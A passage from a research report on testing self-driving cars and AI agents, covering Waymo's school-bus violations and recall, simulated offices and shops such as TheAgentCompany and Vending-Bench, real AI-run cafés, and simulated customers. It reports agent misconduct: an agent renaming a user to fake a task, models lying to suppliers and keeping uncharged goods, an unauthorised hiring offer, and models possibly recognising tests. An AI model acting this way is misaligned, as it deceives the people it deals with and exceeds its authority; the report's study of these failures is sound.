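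Austin had much better records than Atlanta, because cameras on its buses capture vehicles that pass an extended stop arm. The city's school district, Austin ISD, told Waymo in a letter of 20 November 2025, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, that it had recorded 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, the car drove past the bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it and while the student was still in the road. Koopman points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that reports in Atlanta depended on somebody happening to see a violation.

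Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August 2025, which most of the fleet received in mid-September. Waymo's cars already had a feature for moving out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. The new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. After the change, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes drove on because the software classified the car as being in the way.

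The old feature caused this dangerous behavior only in combination with the new prediction method, which might have looked better in tests of prediction alone. Waymo doesn't describe the tests that the August release passed, so it isn't clear whether they included a long wait behind or opposite a school bus.

Engineers identified the fault in October. Waymo installed a fix between 5 and 17 November after what it calls "successful validation", which it doesn't describe. It had told the district on 5 November that updates were in place, but five more violations followed. These are weak evidence against the fix, because some of the cars involved may not have received it yet. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Waymo refused. It said it believed its fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal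 school bus passing* (2025). On 10 December it filed the recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles.

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car was travelling towards a school bus that was picking up students, and it was the first vehicle to stop, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" Four other vehicles passed the bus before an agent in Michigan replied "No". The Waymo car then drove past the extended stop arms, and the car behind it followed.

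The software acted correctly until a human remote agent gave it the wrong answer. The November fix addressed how a car decides on its own to get out of the way, so it may not have been relevant to this incident. The NTSB has not yet explained why the agent answered "No", or what the agent could see. Waymo's tests could not have revealed this failure if they assumed that remote staff answer correctly. To test for it, testers would have to show recorded scenes to real remote agents, under normal time pressure, and measure how often the agents are wrong.

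### Whether the school-bus fix worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query to assess whether Waymo's recall remedy was adequate. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the cars Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026). Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had found happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The agency will also investigate what caused the later incidents.

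This doesn't prove that the fix failed. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, or roughly 18 million miles at the fleet's pace that autumn. The fleet was growing quickly, so it drove far more miles afterward. If, for example, the cars drove 100 million miles on school days after the fix, and 60% of the incidents happened then, the rate per mile would have fallen by almost three-quarters. Publicity may also have led people to report more of the later incidents. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026).

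Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging if its account is complete, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without being cited. NHTSA has closed its first inquiry in favor of the query. The NTSB's investigation is still open, and Koopman expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

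Austin's cameras offered an easy way to check the fix. At the earlier pace of 1.5 violations a week, two school weeks without a violation would have been good evidence of some improvement under the zero-failure rule, but showing that the fix had removed at least 90% of violations would have taken about 20 such weeks. By the time Campus Safety published *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) in early January, the district's count had risen by only one, to 20, although holidays took up much of that period. This suggests the fix helped but did not solve the whole problem.

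### Sorting the failures by cause

Most of these failures had more than one cause, so for each cause the table lists the clearest case and others it contributed to.

| Cause | Clearest case | Also involved in | A way to test for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A scenario nobody wrote for the software | Uber in Tempe | Possibly the flooded road | Compare the scenario library with what safety drivers and their trainers already know |
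| A wrong model of other road users | The towed pickup | Cruise; the August 2025 school-bus release | Simulate unusual movement, and collisions between other people |
| Events after the first error | Cruise's dragging | Uber's one-second braking pause | Continue the test after an impact or a missed detection |
| People and organizations outside the tested boundary | The remote agent's "No" | Uber's operator; Cruise's reports to regulators | Put the real staff in the test, and hold drills |
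| Many cars failing together | The power cut | The towed pickup; freeway construction zones | Simulate the whole fleet and its remote staff |
| A fix that was not proven | School buses | Freeway construction zones | Count failures after the fix, with records the developer doesn't control |

Perception played some part in the Tempe and Cruise crashes, and perhaps in the collisions with barriers and the construction-zone incidents, so more realistic sensor data might have helped there. Most of the tests in the last column need little realistic sensor data. They require staff time, access to records, and people whose job is to look for situations the developer left out, so they use less computing than generated video but are harder to automate.

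### Setting the failures against the crash record

Waymo has far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and these failures don't contradict that. When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars have twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025). Waymo reported no collisions from the school-bus fault and no injuries from the barriers or the towed pickup. If such faults had been hurting many people, the crash record would probably be worse.

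Crash statistics leave out violations that end safely. Nineteen violations without a collision are still consistent with a collision risk of up to about one in seven per violation, and the person most at risk is a child on foot.

Human drivers are a poor standard here too, since five of them passed the same bus as the Waymo car on 12 January. Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars have been perhaps ten times worse than people at obeying school-bus rules, while Waymo maintains that its cars were better than people from the start. Comparing the two properly would require counting how many stopped buses each group met.

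Another case from that month shows a limit of comparing emergency responses. On 23 January, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a nine-year-old girl who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school. Her injuries were minor, and both agencies are investigating. Waymo says the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her (Shepardson, 2026, *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*). NHTSA notes that it was drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. A reference driver like NIEON could help judge the car's braking, but not its approach speed.

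One reader replied to Koopman's article that a few rare weaknesses may be worth accepting if driverless cars save many lives overall. That is a good argument against banning the cars, but Austin had asked only for a pause at certain hours. Even a pause would have added some risk, because human drivers, who crash more often, would have made some of the trips instead. Koopman suggests narrower measures, such as safety drivers in the cars or bus-tracking data to help them avoid the buses. In 2026 Waymo itself restricted its cars when it found problems with floods and freeway construction, and kept the rest of its service running.

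## Building a realistic workplace for an agent, and what it costs

Simulated camera images for driving take a lot of computing and still differ from real ones. A general agent takes in text, files and pictures of a screen, which a computer can copy perfectly. Testers can often install the same software the agent will use at work and fill it with invented records, so part of a simulated workplace can be more realistic than any simulated street. The people, rules and delayed consequences around the software are much harder to copy, and they caused many of the problems when companies let agents run real shops.

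### Matching the parts of a driving test

Each of the six parts of a driving test has a rough counterpart at work.

| Part of a driving test | Counterpart for an agent | What testers can reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Screens, files, messages and replies from software tools | An exact copy, if the test runs the same software |
| Actuation | Databases, permissions, usage limits and delays | A close copy of software they can install, but only an imitation of a service that its supplier hosts |
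| Localization | The agent's record of what it has done so far | The agent's real notes and memory, but usually over a much shorter job |
| Control computer | The model and the program that connects it to its tools | The real thing |
| Scenario | The task, and the company's records and rules | Invented records, and whatever rules somebody has written down |
| Actors | Colleagues, customers and suppliers | Usually other language models |

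The result of an agent's command depends on databases and permissions, much as a car's braking depends on its tyres and the road. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how an agent might update a customer's record but fail to add the matching comment to a support ticket, which leaves the two systems in disagreement. Company systems may also hold conflicting records, limit how many requests the agent can make, or go offline. A test copy in which every command succeeds at once leaves out these problems, just as a driving simulation with perfect grip leaves out slippery roads.

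Recordings of an agent's work have the same limit as recordings of a drive, but are still useful for some questions. *READY or Not* (2026), a framework for deciding whether an agent is ready for use, separates the cases by whether human oversight changes what the agent does next. Suppose a company wants to know which finished reports a manager should check. The answer doesn't affect how the agent writes them, so testers can run the agent once and try many checking rules on the recordings. If the manager can step in halfway through, the agent's later work changes, and testers need new runs for each rule.

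### Where the match breaks down

Traffic rules are public and apply to everyone in a city, while a company's rules may be scattered over several documents, some out of date, and experienced staff know others that nobody has written down. An agent may also face scheduling conflicts that have little equivalent in driving, such as needing an approval that takes two days for a job due tomorrow.

Many older tests left these things out. *CHI-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on healthcare procedures, compares itself with earlier benchmarks such as WebArena (websites) and OSWorld (a computer desktop). Neither gives the agent company policies or anyone to talk to, and the agent can see everything relevant on the screen. A high score on either is evidence that an agent can operate software, but not that it can follow a hospital's rules.

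A car can only steer, accelerate and brake, while an agent can do almost anything its software allows. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song et al., 2024) describes an agent that couldn't find the right colleague in a chat program, so it changed another user's name to that colleague's. Testers can't list all such shortcuts in advance. A driving simulator can automatically detect a collision, but no general check detects harm in an office, so testers have to decide for each task what the agent must not do.

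Consequences can also take much longer to appear than in driving. Waymo trusts its reruns of safety-driver takeovers for only a few seconds. If an agent orders the wrong stock or makes a careless promise to a supplier, the trouble may start weeks later, and a test that stops when the agent finishes its task will miss it.

### Building a simulated company

Xu and colleagues built an imaginary software start-up with 175 tasks. They searched a US government database of occupations for jobs that employ many people at high salaries, then dropped those that involve a lot of physical work, such as nursing. They chose a software company because it could include programmers, managers, and finance and personnel staff.

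They then installed four open-source programs, for storing code, sharing documents, planning projects and chatting. They filled these with data from real software projects and records they wrote themselves. The agent works in an isolated workspace with a browser, a code editor and a command line. It can chat with colleagues simulated by a language model. The testers can reset the whole company to its starting state, so every agent starts under the same conditions.

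Each task has a written instruction and a list of checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one finance task, for example, the agent has to contact the right finance director about an ambiguous question. After the run, a program inspects the files, databases and messages to see which checkpoints the agent passed. If the work is too open-ended for that, a language model grades it against written criteria. The score is:

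score = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns eight points out of ten therefore scores 0.4, while one that earns all ten scores 1. This suits an employer who has little use for an unfinished job. But the formula subtracts nothing for damage. An agent that deleted another team's folder during the task could still score 1 if no checkpoint covered that folder.

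Twenty students, engineers and project managers spent more than two months and about 3,000 hours on the tasks, or about 17 hours per task. They had to show that each grading program worked and that a correct solution got full marks, and someone who hadn't written the tasks checked them all at the end. If their time cost $100 an hour, the work would have cost about $300,000, or $1,700 per task.

Running the tests was far cheaper. The best agent, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost about $4 per task, or about $735 for one pass through all 175. It completed 30% of the tasks, but much stronger models have appeared since, so that figure is out of date. The agents did better at programming than at administrative and financial work. The researchers suggest that this is partly because companies keep their administrative and financial data private, so developers have little of it for training.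 The lack of public data also makes it hard for testers to build realistic office tasks.

The simulated company is simpler than a real one. Most of its tasks are straightforward because a program has to be able to grade them, and the researchers wrote many of them from their own knowledge of such workplaces. They also had no human results to compare with the agents'. *TheMCPCompany* (2025) built on the same company to create an environment with many more tools.

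### Rules the agent can't see

Real business software often makes changes that nobody explicitly requested. *World of Workflows* (2026) tests how agents handle such changes on ServiceNow, a commercial platform for managing faults, equipment, purchases and expenses. The test includes hidden workflows, which are automatic rules that change other records after the agent acts.

Suppose an agent marks an employee's laptop as returned. A hidden rule might then close the employee's account, and another might cancel an open expense claim. The software's reply confirms only that the laptop is back. An audit log could show the later changes but not the rules that caused them, so the agent would have to work out the rules from what it had seen before.

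This imitates a company's "physics" better than a database in which each command changes one thing, but it also makes grading harder. A checkpoint that covers only the laptop's record would pass the agent, so testers have to compare the whole database before and after the run and decide which changes were acceptable.

Testers who use a commercial platform also give up some control. Xu and colleagues chose software they could host themselves so that the test would stay the same over time. If a supplier changes its hosted platform, scores from before and after the change may not be comparable.

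### What the market charges

Companies that don't want to build an environment can buy one. Barber and Denain's article for the research organization Epoch AI draws on information from 18 people at AI developers and the start-ups that supply them. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry research firm, reported the cost of a basic copy of a website.

| What the buyer gets | Reported price | Who gave the figure |
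|---|---|---|
| One task with its grading program | $200 to $2,000, and rarely $20,000 | Several interviewees |
| A copied website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| A detailed copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | One interviewee |
| A supply contract with an AI developer | Often six or seven figures per quarter | Interviewees |
| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the ordinary price | Two start-up founders |

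SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of copied websites. At this price, every hundred would cost about $2 million. Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report by The Information, a technology news site, that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. These figures come from a small number of people in a secretive market, some of whom sell environments.

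Developers buy most of these environments to train models. The model attempts each task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training reinforces the strategies that worked. An employee at one supplier estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for testing by 10 or 20 to one.

Tasks sold for training may not suit a tester. A developer may discard a training task once the model passes it about 70% of the time, because the model has little left to learn from it. A hospital testing an agent that books appointments needs tasks the agent nearly always passes, so that it can find out whether the agent fails once in 100 attempts or once in 10,000. The supplier may also have sold the same tasks to the developer whose model the hospital is testing. The agent could then do well because it had practised them, so the hospital may need exclusive rights to its tasks.

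A researcher at an AI developer told Barber and Denain that many copied websites are hastily made, full of bugs and useless. Interviewees worried most about models that earn a high score without doing the task, for example by finding the answer online or in a later version of the code that already contains the fix. Suppliers often need many attempts to make a grading program that resists this. A task that no model ever passes may be impossible, so someone who hasn't seen the answer should try to solve it.

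Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues that cheap tasks waste more money than they save. Mechanize, which sells environments, expects a typical attempt at a task to grow from about 100,000 tokens (pieces of text) to about 500,000 within a year. At its assumed price of $15 per million tokens, each attempt would then cost $7.50. It estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, enough for 320 such attempts, and a faulty task would waste all of it. This argument is weaker for testing, where each task runs far fewer times, but testers have a better reason to pay for good tasks because a faulty one can make an unsafe agent look safe.

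### Running costs and upkeep

The cost of a test environment has three parts. Suppose a hospital wants to test an agent that handles appointments. It pays $300,000 for a detailed copy of its booking system and $1,000 for each of 300 tasks, so building the test environment costs $600,000.

Running every task ten times at $4 per run costs $12,000. If the agent passed all 3,000 runs, the zero-failure rule would suggest a failure rate below one in 1,000. The rule assumes that the tasks are a fair sample of the hospital's work and that the runs are independent, but ten attempts at one task reveal less than attempts at ten different tasks. Still, the hospital can repeat the whole test for a small fraction of what the simulated workplace cost to build, while each extra mile with a safety driver costs about as much as the last.

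The third part is upkeep, because a safety test has to match the hospital's current software and rules. SemiAnalysis calls copied websites a one-time purchase that developers reuse for later models. That works for training, because a model can learn to use forms and menus from an old version of a website. If changes to the hospital's software or rules break 5% of the test's tasks each month, and repairing a task costs half as much as writing it, the hospital pays $7,500 a month, or $90,000 a year, plus the cost of updating the copied booking system. These percentages are assumptions, and a hospital that often changes its rules would pay more.

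The language models used inside the test also need upkeep. Xu et al. used one version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for all their simulated colleagues and for grading. If a developer withdraws such a model, the testers would have to replace it and rerun some of the earlier agents to find out whether a change in scores came from the new agent or from the new simulated colleagues.

### A simulated vending machine and real shops

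The start-up Andon Labs tests agents in simulated and real businesses. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent gets $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It finds suppliers, negotiates by email, stocks the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on factors such as price, season, weather and the day of the week. The agent's score is its bank balance at the end of the year.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports the results up to September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with an average of $15,515, and each simulated year cost $810 in model usage fees. GPT-6 Sol made $14,428 with $104 in fees. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* quotes an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000.

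Agents faced different problems when they ran real vending machines. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). Agents made the business decisions, and people could restock the machines for a fee. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes one of these businesses, which started in Anthropic's San Francisco office and lost money in its first phase. In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, showed the agent what it had paid for each item, and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. After that, the business rarely had a loss-making week.

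Anthropic thinks making the agent follow procedures was among the most useful changes. But the models, tools and instructions all changed during the project, and customers had begun to tire of demanding discounts, so it is hard to know how much each change helped. The result still suggests that a test without a company's real procedures could make an agent look worse than it would be at work.

The real customers found weaknesses that a bank balance would hardly reveal. One customer proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for delivery in January. The agent and its supervising agent were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When an employee reported thefts, the agent tried to hire that person as a security officer for $10 an hour, though this was below California's minimum wage and the agent had no authority to hire anyone. These customers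 weren't typical, because many were trying to trick the agent for fun.

Approvals worked poorly as well. The supervising agent granted requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. It used the same model as the agent it supervised, and Anthropic found that the two shared many blind spots. A test that includes an approval step therefore needs a simulated manager about as strict as the real one.

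Andon Labs improved the simulation using what it had learned from the real machines. Vending-Bench 2 added dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, much as Waymo added scenarios that its safety drivers had encountered on the road.

### Larger businesses and missing customers

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the project grew within a year into AI-run stores and cafés. The stores and cafés had more trouble than the vending machines. An agent called Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, has managed a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026, while human staff do the physical work. *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports, citing the Associated Press, that by mid-May the café had sold $5,700 worth of goods and spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget.

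Mona arranged electricity, job advertisements and a permit for outdoor seating, but it did worse at routine ordering. On some days it bought too much bread, and on others it ordered too late, so the staff had to take sandwiches off the menu. It also bought 3,000 rubber gloves. An Andon Labs employee suggested that earlier orders had dropped out of the text the model can consider at once. A short test would not have exposed this problem, which is like a localization failure in driving because the agent had lost track of where it was in its own work.

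Some of the early spending went on setting up the café, but seven months after it opened, customers still made fewer than ten purchases on most days (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*). On many days, the fees for running the model equalled or exceeded the café's revenue.

*KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that an AI-run store in San Francisco was also losing money in September, though its employees were content. The store's agent, Luna, dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that somebody first had to remind Luna of the policy it had written.

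Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lets agents invent online businesses and compete for real profits. In December 2026, it listed 15 businesses, including a funeral-programme printer and a translation service. Together they had made 12 sales. All 15 were losing money, and their losses totalled $2,742. New businesses often lose money at first, so these results may improve.

None of this measures the reality gap the way paired driving tests do. The real and simulated businesses used different models and sold different things, and a café has to pay for staff and supplies that a vending machine doesn't need. Still, one clear cause of the difference seems to be that the simulation supplies customers whenever the price and weather are right, while a real café or website may attract hardly anyone. A good score in Vending-Bench is therefore evidence that an agent can manage stock and suppliers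 for a year, but not that it can find customers.

The simulation has also exposed misconduct without harming a real supplier. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the resulting amounts. GPT-6 Sol lied to suppliers and kept goods they had never charged it for, yet it had the second-highest score. Andon Labs couldn't detect the misconduct from the bank balance, so it had to search the models' emails, notes and reasoning.

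Andon Labs ran each of three new models six times, and a run produces 3,000 to 6,000 messages. At ten seconds per message, a person would need 150 to 300 hours to read them all. Testers can use another model to pick out suspicious passages, but then they have to check how many it misses. They also can't assume that an agent would treat real suppliers the way it treated simulated ones, because it may have recognized the test.

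### What testers can copy cheaply

A company that tests an agent for its own use may not need to buy a copy of its main software, because many IT departments already keep a test version for trying out updates. Testers can fill it with invented records, give the agent the permissions it would have at work, and make some commands run slowly or fail. Other companies' services are more expensive to copy, and testers need to compare each copy with the real service before trusting it.

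Slow consequences are harder to simulate. Testers can run a simulated year in far less than a year, but they have to decide in advance how customers and suppliers will respond to what the agent does. A company's past records can help with familiar events such as late deliveries, but they contain much less about how people would respond to an AI manager that works around the clock and sometimes forgets its own policies.

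Unwritten rules don't take much computing to reproduce, but someone has to find them. The hospital could ask experienced clerks to carry out each of its 300 tasks from the written instructions alone and note anything else they needed to know. At two hours per task and $40 an hour, this would cost $24,000. The exercise would also show whether every task was possible and give the hospital a human result to compare with the agent's. Some of the missing knowledge may be very simple. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs in the café's first week, although the café had no stove.

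## Simulating the people an agent deals with

Experienced clerks can tell testers about a workplace's unwritten rules, but a test also needs someone or something to play the customers, colleagues and managers. In most tests a language model plays these roles, which makes conversations cheap and easy to repeat. When researchers used real people instead, the agent usually did worse. Newer simulated users are closer to real people in some respects, but most of the evidence comes from tests in which the agent has one short conversation with one customer.

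### How a simulated customer works

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests customer-service agents in an online shop (115 tasks) and at an airline (50 tasks). One language model is the agent, and another plays the customer from instructions that the agent can't see. In one task, the customer wants to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches and a thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If no clicky keyboard is also full-size and backlit, the customer wants to exchange only the thermostat.

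The two models take turns writing messages. The agent has a written company policy and software tools for finding orders, checking stock and making exchanges. The customer is supposed to reveal details gradually, without inventing any, and to end the conversation once the agent has met the request. A program then compares the shop's database with the one correct final state and checks whether the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed. An agent that orders a clicky keyboard without a backlight fails, even if the conversation was pleasant.

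The customer's wording varies between runs, so an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. Yao and colleagues therefore also report pass^k, the chance that an agent passes all of k attempts at a task. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of passing, the agent passes all of eight attempts only about 43% of the time.

The successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too, as in technical support, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

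### Putting people in the customer's place

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in τ-bench's 165 tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which produced 495 conversations. The researchers then ran the same agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with 31 simulated users.

They summarized the comparison in the User-Sim Index, the average of six scores out of 100. Four scores cover behavior. For each habit, such as writing very short messages, the researchers calculate:

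score = 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H)

M is the simulated users' rate and H is the human rate. For example, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of those from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. That gives a score of about 7. The table shows how well the three groups of people matched one another and how well DeepSeek-V3.1, the best simulator, matched them.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | Best simulator |
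|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much users reveal, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Doubt, certainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Frustration, accusations and changes of plan | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes | How often the agent succeeds, by difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | Users' opinions of the agent afterwards | 97.4 | 74.3 |
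| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. Zhou and colleagues call this "easy mode". One person who wanted to return an air purifier typed only a name and postcode, wasn't sure which order it was, and needed eight turns. As the simulated user, GPT-4o gave complete, polite answers and finished in three. In another task, the agent found the wrong booking. The person repeated that it was wrong, while GPT-4o apologized and suggested another booking.

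Real customers may be harder still, because the participants were acting and the researchers discarded conversations that a language model judged careless. The measure of reactions to errors is crude, because it counts certain words in all of a user's messages, whether or not the agent has just made a mistake.

More capable models don't reliably simulate users better. OpenAI's models improved from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, well below the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash at 74.7. A likely reason is that developers train these models to be helpful and clear, which many customers are not. In a trial on 50 tasks, telling GPT-5 mini to be vaguer, more doubtful and more easily annoyed made it less polite but too uncertain, and its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

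Participants also disagreed with the database check. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it marked as passes. Participants may have overlooked an incorrect item or payment, so the check wasn't necessarily wrong. But a passing score on τ-bench is weak evidence that customers would be satisfied.

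### Errors that the average hides

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. On the 115 shop tasks, the agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If two developers tested their agents with different simulated customers, a difference of nearly nine points could easily decide which agent a company buys.

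The researchers then chose 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty, from tasks that the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had always passed. People in four countries did four tasks each. To compare the results, the researchers used a calibration error:

error = w₁|h₁ − s₁| + w₂|h₂ − s₂| + … + w₆|h₆ − s₆|

Here hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users at that level, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. The absolute values stop an overestimate at one level from cancelling an underestimate at another.

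For participants in the United States, the error was 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, which it had never passed with simulated users, and 39.0% of the time on tasks it had passed 60% of the time in simulation. These two groups of tasks account for more than half of the total error.

Chance probably explains some of it. An agent with a true success rate of 20% would fail five runs in a row about a third of the time, so some of the "impossible" tasks may just have had unlucky simulated runs. New simulated runs on the same tasks would show how much of the error remained.

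| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| US, Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

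The tasks averaged 50% success in simulation by design. Speakers of Standard American English matched that average almost exactly, but the error for them was still nearly 12 points. The gap between speakers of Standard American English and African American Vernacular English remained statistically significant after the researchers controlled for age, education and experience with AI. But one group was white and the other Black, so the study can't separate dialect from other differences between them. The oldest group of African American Vernacular English speakers also had only 22 people. The differences between countries weren't significant.

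Adjusting the simulated user for one group can make it worse for another. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, the calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English.

The causes of failure also differed. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 49% of the failures with simulated users, but only 24% of those with people. They blamed the user alone for 62% of the failures with people, often because the person had misunderstood the task or only partly followed it. These failures still matter to a company, because its agent will have to deal with such customers.

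The two studies are not fully independent, because both use τ-bench, in which later audits found faulty tasks. Their agents are also now well behind the best models. When Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their work with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, the ranking of five simulated users changed little, but no people took part in that check.

### Newer simulated users

Researchers have since trained models to play users. Meta's *MIMESIS* (Phan, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) was trained on real conversations in which people had also recorded their private reasons and reactions. Its developers rewarded it for showing 13 awkward habits they found in those conversations, such as adding new demands, refusing to answer a question, or judging the agent by an unstated standard. It scored higher than the leading general models on the User-Sim Index and three other measures.

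In *MIMESIS*, Phan and colleagues report that an agent succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench tasks when people played the users, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when leading general models did. With every specially trained simulator they tested, its success rate was within 10.3 points of the human figure. However, the earlier study also got 63.6%, using GPT-5.2 as the agent, while *MIMESIS* names GPT-5.5. If *MIMESIS* reused the old figure, part of the gap between human and simulated users could come from a better agent. Still, the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) also describes trained user models that substantially lowered assistants' apparent performance.

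The finding that simulated users seldom push back is already partly out of date. In *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, Huang (2026) took real conversations in which an assistant had clearly disagreed or agreed with something the user believed, and had models write the user's next message. Real users pushed back after 20.5% of disagreements and 8.2% of agreements. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It mostly objected when the assistant was wrong, even if that meant disputing the opinion of the user it was playing. Claude Opus 5.5 distinguished disagreement from agreement about as well as real users did, but pushed back at least twice as often. Language models labelled all the reactions, so the exact rates are uncertain.

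Some tasks may not need a lifelike user. *Exploratory, Communicative, and Deployable* (2026) tested a robot agent that asks people which object they mean. The agent succeeded in 27 of 50 tasks with a real person and 29 with a simulated one, even though the real person's replies averaged 4 words and the simulated person's averaged 30. Fifty tasks are too few to rule out a gap like the one on τ-bench, but a short factual answer is probably much easier to imitate than a complaint. Tests are also becoming more varied. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) includes emotional customers in ten domains.

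### Checking simulated customers against a real market

In most of these studies, participants had assigned goals, but real customers can lose interest. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) examines whether simulated customers do too, using data from 2,790 sales conversations between an AI agent and parents using a Chinese matchmaking service. Of these conversations, 793 ended in a payment.

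Chen took 374 of these conversations and, at several points in each, gave a language model the real history so far and had it write the parent's next message. Another model rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). Simulated messages scored only 0.09 points higher than real ones for parents who later paid, but 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Parents who didn't pay resisted the sale in 25.1% of real messages, compared with 13.5% of simulated ones. In one case, the real parent wrote "Busy", while the model wrote a question about the price.

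Telling the model that it could be bored or impatient almost removed the average error. The model was then 0.10 steps too keen when playing non-buyers and 0.19 steps too reluctant when playing buyers, so the gap between the groups barely changed. Chen concludes that the model had learned to show disinterest without learning which people should show it.

That conclusion is too strong, because even a perfect simulator would produce some of this gap. Suppose two parents have had identical conversations so far, and then one leaves while the other asks the price and buys. The simulator has the same input in both cases, so it should leave half the time. It will then seem too keen compared with the first parent and too reluctant compared with the second.

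Another of Chen's results avoids this problem because it doesn't sort parents by what they did later. After a sales pitch, 45% of real parents seemed to be considering the purchase, compared with 75% of simulated ones. A company that used this simulation to choose its sales tactics would probably pick ones that are too pushy. The evidence comes from one unusual market, but the real parents were spending their own money.

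Traffic models, including those in the Sim Agents Challenge, also reproduce average behavior better than rare behavior. When a general language model plays a customer, there is a further problem, because its training makes it more helpful than an ordinary customer.

### Whether the scores detect bad simulated users

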